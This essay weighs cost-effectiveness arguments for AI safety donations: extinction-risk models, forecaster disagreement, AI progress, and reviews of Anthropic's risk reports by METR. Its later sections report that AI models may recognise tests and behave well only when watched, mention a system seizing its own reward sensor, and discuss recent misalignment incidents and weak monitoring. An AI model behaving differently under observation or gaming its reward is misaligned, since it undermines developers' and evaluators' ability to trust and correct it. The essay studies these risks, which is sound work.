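Each use of the gambit also shrinks the estimate. Thorstad quotes a blogger who multiplies 10⁵² future people by a 0.01% chance that the figure is right, and then by a 1 in 10²⁰ cut in the risk of extinction, to get 10²⁸ lives. Multiplying that by 1% thirteen times would still leave a hundred lives. But three days later the same blogger used the gambit again, in answer to doubts about fanaticism. Thorstad calls his own strategy "shedding zeroes". He doesn't expect any single objection to refute the case, but several together may remove enough orders of magnitude to do so. Smaller estimates need fewer such reductions.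 Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound of 80,000 present lives for $1 billion falls to eight lives when multiplied by 1% twice.

Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes at the start of his essay, had argued that a donor who is unsure how the future will go should take a weighted average across every model she finds credible, including those she thinks unlikely. Even if she is 99% confident in a model with low stakes, the other 1% can supply nearly all of the expected value. Showing that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false therefore doesn't show that the stakes are low. Chappell allowed an exception for cases where a scenario with the opposite stakes cancels out the high-stakes one.

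An earlier paper by Thorstad had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive", but Chappell argued that an inconclusive case may be good enough. In the comments on the essay, Chappell also denied that Thorstad's joke scenarios were remotely as credible as the time of perils. That seems right, because most people want humanity to survive and will work to make it safer, whereas nobody is working toward compulsory Christmas carols. But this doesn't establish whether a donor should give the time of perils a probability of 1% or 0.001%.

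### Constant danger and passing danger

The value of preventing extinction depends heavily on what happens afterwards. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it. The expected value of the future is then

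v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a programme removes a tenth of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If r is 20%, the risk this century falls to 18%, so the programme has a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If it does, humanity gains the present century and the expected future after it, worth v + 4v, or 5v. The programme is worth 2% of that, which is 0.1v, or a tenth of the value of a century.

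If r were 2%, the programme would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival would be worth 50v, so the result would again be 0.1v. In general, removing a fraction f of the risk is worth fr × v/r, which is fv. A higher risk gives the programme more to prevent but shortens the future that prevention saves, and the two effects cancel.

The result is very different if the risk stays at 20% for a while and then falls. The table shows what the same programme is then worth, in centuries.

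| How long the 20% risk lasts | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| For ever | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the best case, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century, after which it can expect another 9,999 centuries. Getting through the present century is therefore worth about 8,001 centuries, and 2% of that is 160 centuries. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity has almost no chance of reaching the safe period, so the safety of that period hardly matters.

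Other changes to the model raise the programme's value by less. If the programme also removed a tenth of the risk in every future century, and risk were otherwise constant at 20% per century, it would be worth only five-ninths of a century. If the second century were worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the original programme would be worth half a century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends a version of this model that Thorstad developed with Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, adding more complicated patterns of risk and effects that last for different lengths of time.

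Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly enough. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but he finds few details about how that would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. For example, uniting the world's nations would give each large country a reason to care about everyone, not just its own citizens. But many nations contain at least 5% of the world's people, so this would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to them. He is also sceptical of the argument that richer societies will spend more on safety.

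However, he sets aside the most important argument here, that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils by managing the other dangers. AI also fits the constant-risk model less well than nuclear weapons do. Nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as they exist, but much of the danger from AI may come from a single transition and would be over if humanity survived it.

The model also lets us put numbers on Chappell's argument. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and gives 1% to the best case in the table. Surviving this century is then worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 8,001, or about 85 centuries. That is seventeen times what her preferred model implies, so she would be badly wrong to rely on that model alone. If she gives the best case only a 1 in 10,000 chance, it adds less than one century to the original five. One commenter on Thorstad's essay would probably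 side with Chappell against anyone who gave the time of perils a probability below about 1 in 10,000.

The donor's probability also has to depend on how much the scenario promises. If the later risk is 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the stakes are about ten times as large. A donor who gives both versions a 1% probability, without asking whether the safer one is harder to achieve, makes the same mistake as Bostrom's Pascal, who loses his wallet because he doesn't lower his probability as the mugger promises more.

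### Which versions of the AI case need the far future

Thorstad's arithmetic most weakens claims that AI safety work is astronomically better than everything else. It could also undermine any case for donations whose chance of success is so small that only trillions of future lives could justify them.

A constant risk of extinction weakens more moderate claims much less. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate was 10¹⁴ future lives, or 10,000 centuries with ten billion people in each. If the risk is 20% per century, averting extinction saves an expected five centuries, or 50 billion lives. That is 2,000 times fewer, so saving a life through their $1 billion programme would cost $2,000 instead of $1. The programme would still save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it really lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 and the donor counts people born in the next few centuries.

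Other versions, such as a rich government's case for protecting its own citizens, don't need to count future generations. The cancellation in Thorstad's model doesn't occur for people alive now. If the risk this century doubles, a programme that removes a given fraction of it saves twice as many people alive now, whatever happens in later centuries. These versions avoid the dispute about the time of perils, but they depend entirely on how large the risk is now and how far money can reduce it.

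### What forecasters expect

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the largest survey of the people who build AI, covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People who work on these risks give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median chance of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100.

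Forecasters disagree much more than those medians suggest. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Seven answered zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

How a donor combines such estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose she equally trusts two forecasters, one at each of those extremes. The ordinary average is about 18.5%. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.06%, roughly 300 times lower. Chappell's argument supports using the ordinary average, because a donor who thinks either forecaster might be right should count the higher risk at half its value. Even if she gives the higher estimate only a 1% weight, the average is still 0.37%. But Thorstad would ask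 what the 37% forecaster has done to earn a 1% weight.

Some critics go further and argue that these numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Engineers can estimate rarer failures from a tested theory of how a machine works. But Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is at best "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

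That leaves the judgement of good forecasters, who have usually earned their reputations on elections, wars and other events that happen often enough for their forecasts to be scored. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions like these, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less traditional ones. His examples include conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Funders of AI safety also need answers to conditional questions, because they want to know how a grant would change the risk.

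The critics are right that nobody should treat 5% or 25% as a measurement. The survey's lead author argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods, but even a perfect survey can only record what researchers believe, and most of them have no way to check whether they are right.

The same lack of evidence makes it hard to defend a very low figure. A government that ignores every estimate because none is reliable will act as if the risk were close to zero, an assumption that is no better supported. It could instead look for measures that are worth their cost even if the risk is only 0.1%. This approach works less well for a donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets, since her decision may depend on whether the figure is 0.1% or 5%.

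In 2011, Karnofsky advised pulling rough estimates toward a prior, but people disagree about which prior to use for AI risk. One person may start from the many new technologies that did not destroy humanity, and another from the many species that suffered when a more intelligent one spread. Both comparisons are relevant, but neither case is similar enough to AI to settle which prior is right.

### AI progress since 2016

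The evidence about AI progress is far better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

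AI has improved at mathematics faster than most people expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

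Some forecasts were much closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Others expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, in which AI advances extremely quickly during 2027. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

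All of this supports Karnofsky's 2016 claim that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. It does not show that transformative AI has arrived, and Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

Faster progress can also strengthen the overall case at most tenfold, because raising the probability of transformative AI from 10% to 100% would make a programme only ten times as likely to avert a catastrophe. Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and of the share of that risk the programme removes, could each be wrong by factors of thousands, and no mathematics benchmark measures either.

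### Evidence about misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In 2016 Karnofsky illustrated this with an imagined system that seized control of its own reward sensor, but real examples now exist. In September 2026, Cotra described a recent wave of misalignment incidents, after which OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The incidents show that current training methods can produce behaviour that developers don't want, but none was a global catastrophe.

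In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned Anthropic models acting on their own was very low but not entirely negligible. By August 2026, the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the later argument as a series of claims, one of which is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and direct tests of the current ones. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" on two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, as in Karnofsky's model of repeated estimates, but only if they don't share the same errors. Anthropic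 acknowledges that several might share one error, because its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being watched, more than one of these lines of evidence could be misleading.

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from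 the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is good evidence against a high risk from the models of mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about later models, since a model that is safe only because its abilities are limited becomes less safe as they grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

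The October review also bears on what safety work has achieved. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, alignment research has not yet had to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether it could. A donor might conclude that the field needs more money, or that past grants bought little protection. The review doesn't show which is right, because it doesn't examine what would have happened without the grants. It also doesn't show whether the companies would still have slowed their training. Grant-funded researchers may have influenced those decisions, but the incidents might have led to them anyway.

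### Whether the sources are independent

Many of the people behind this evidence know one another or have worked for the same organisations. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was one of Karnofsky's main advisers on the 2016 case, and Karnofsky is one of four main authors on the 2025 report about the risks from Anthropic's models. Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy, which has funded AI Impacts, Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that Todd co-founded.

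METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot do this job because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

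METR has been fairly open about its compromises too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or removed any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

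These ties can bias claims in different directions. An AI company gains if its models look safe, while a safety organisation may find it easier to raise money if they look dangerous. METR's agreement that the risk was low therefore deserves less weight than an outsider's would, and its criticism of the report deserves more, since people with ties to the company had little reason to exaggerate it. Both kinds of organisation gain if people think AI is powerful, which would be a reason to distrust their claims about progress if nobody else could check them, but outsiders can check a proof or a benchmark score.

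They can't do this for forecasts of catastrophe, so it matters more who makes them. The 59 safety leaders' estimates are not independent, because people who think the risk is high are more likely to join the field, and once there they read the same arguments and talk to the same colleagues. The 2,778 researchers are a broader group, and their lower median is probably less affected by this selection. But many of them build AI for a living, which may give them a reason to understate the danger, and most have spent less time on the question.

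Access to better evidence has not solved the problem either. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers must therefore decide how far to trust METR's summary, much as they had to with Karnofsky's in 2016, when his best evidence came from confidential conversations.
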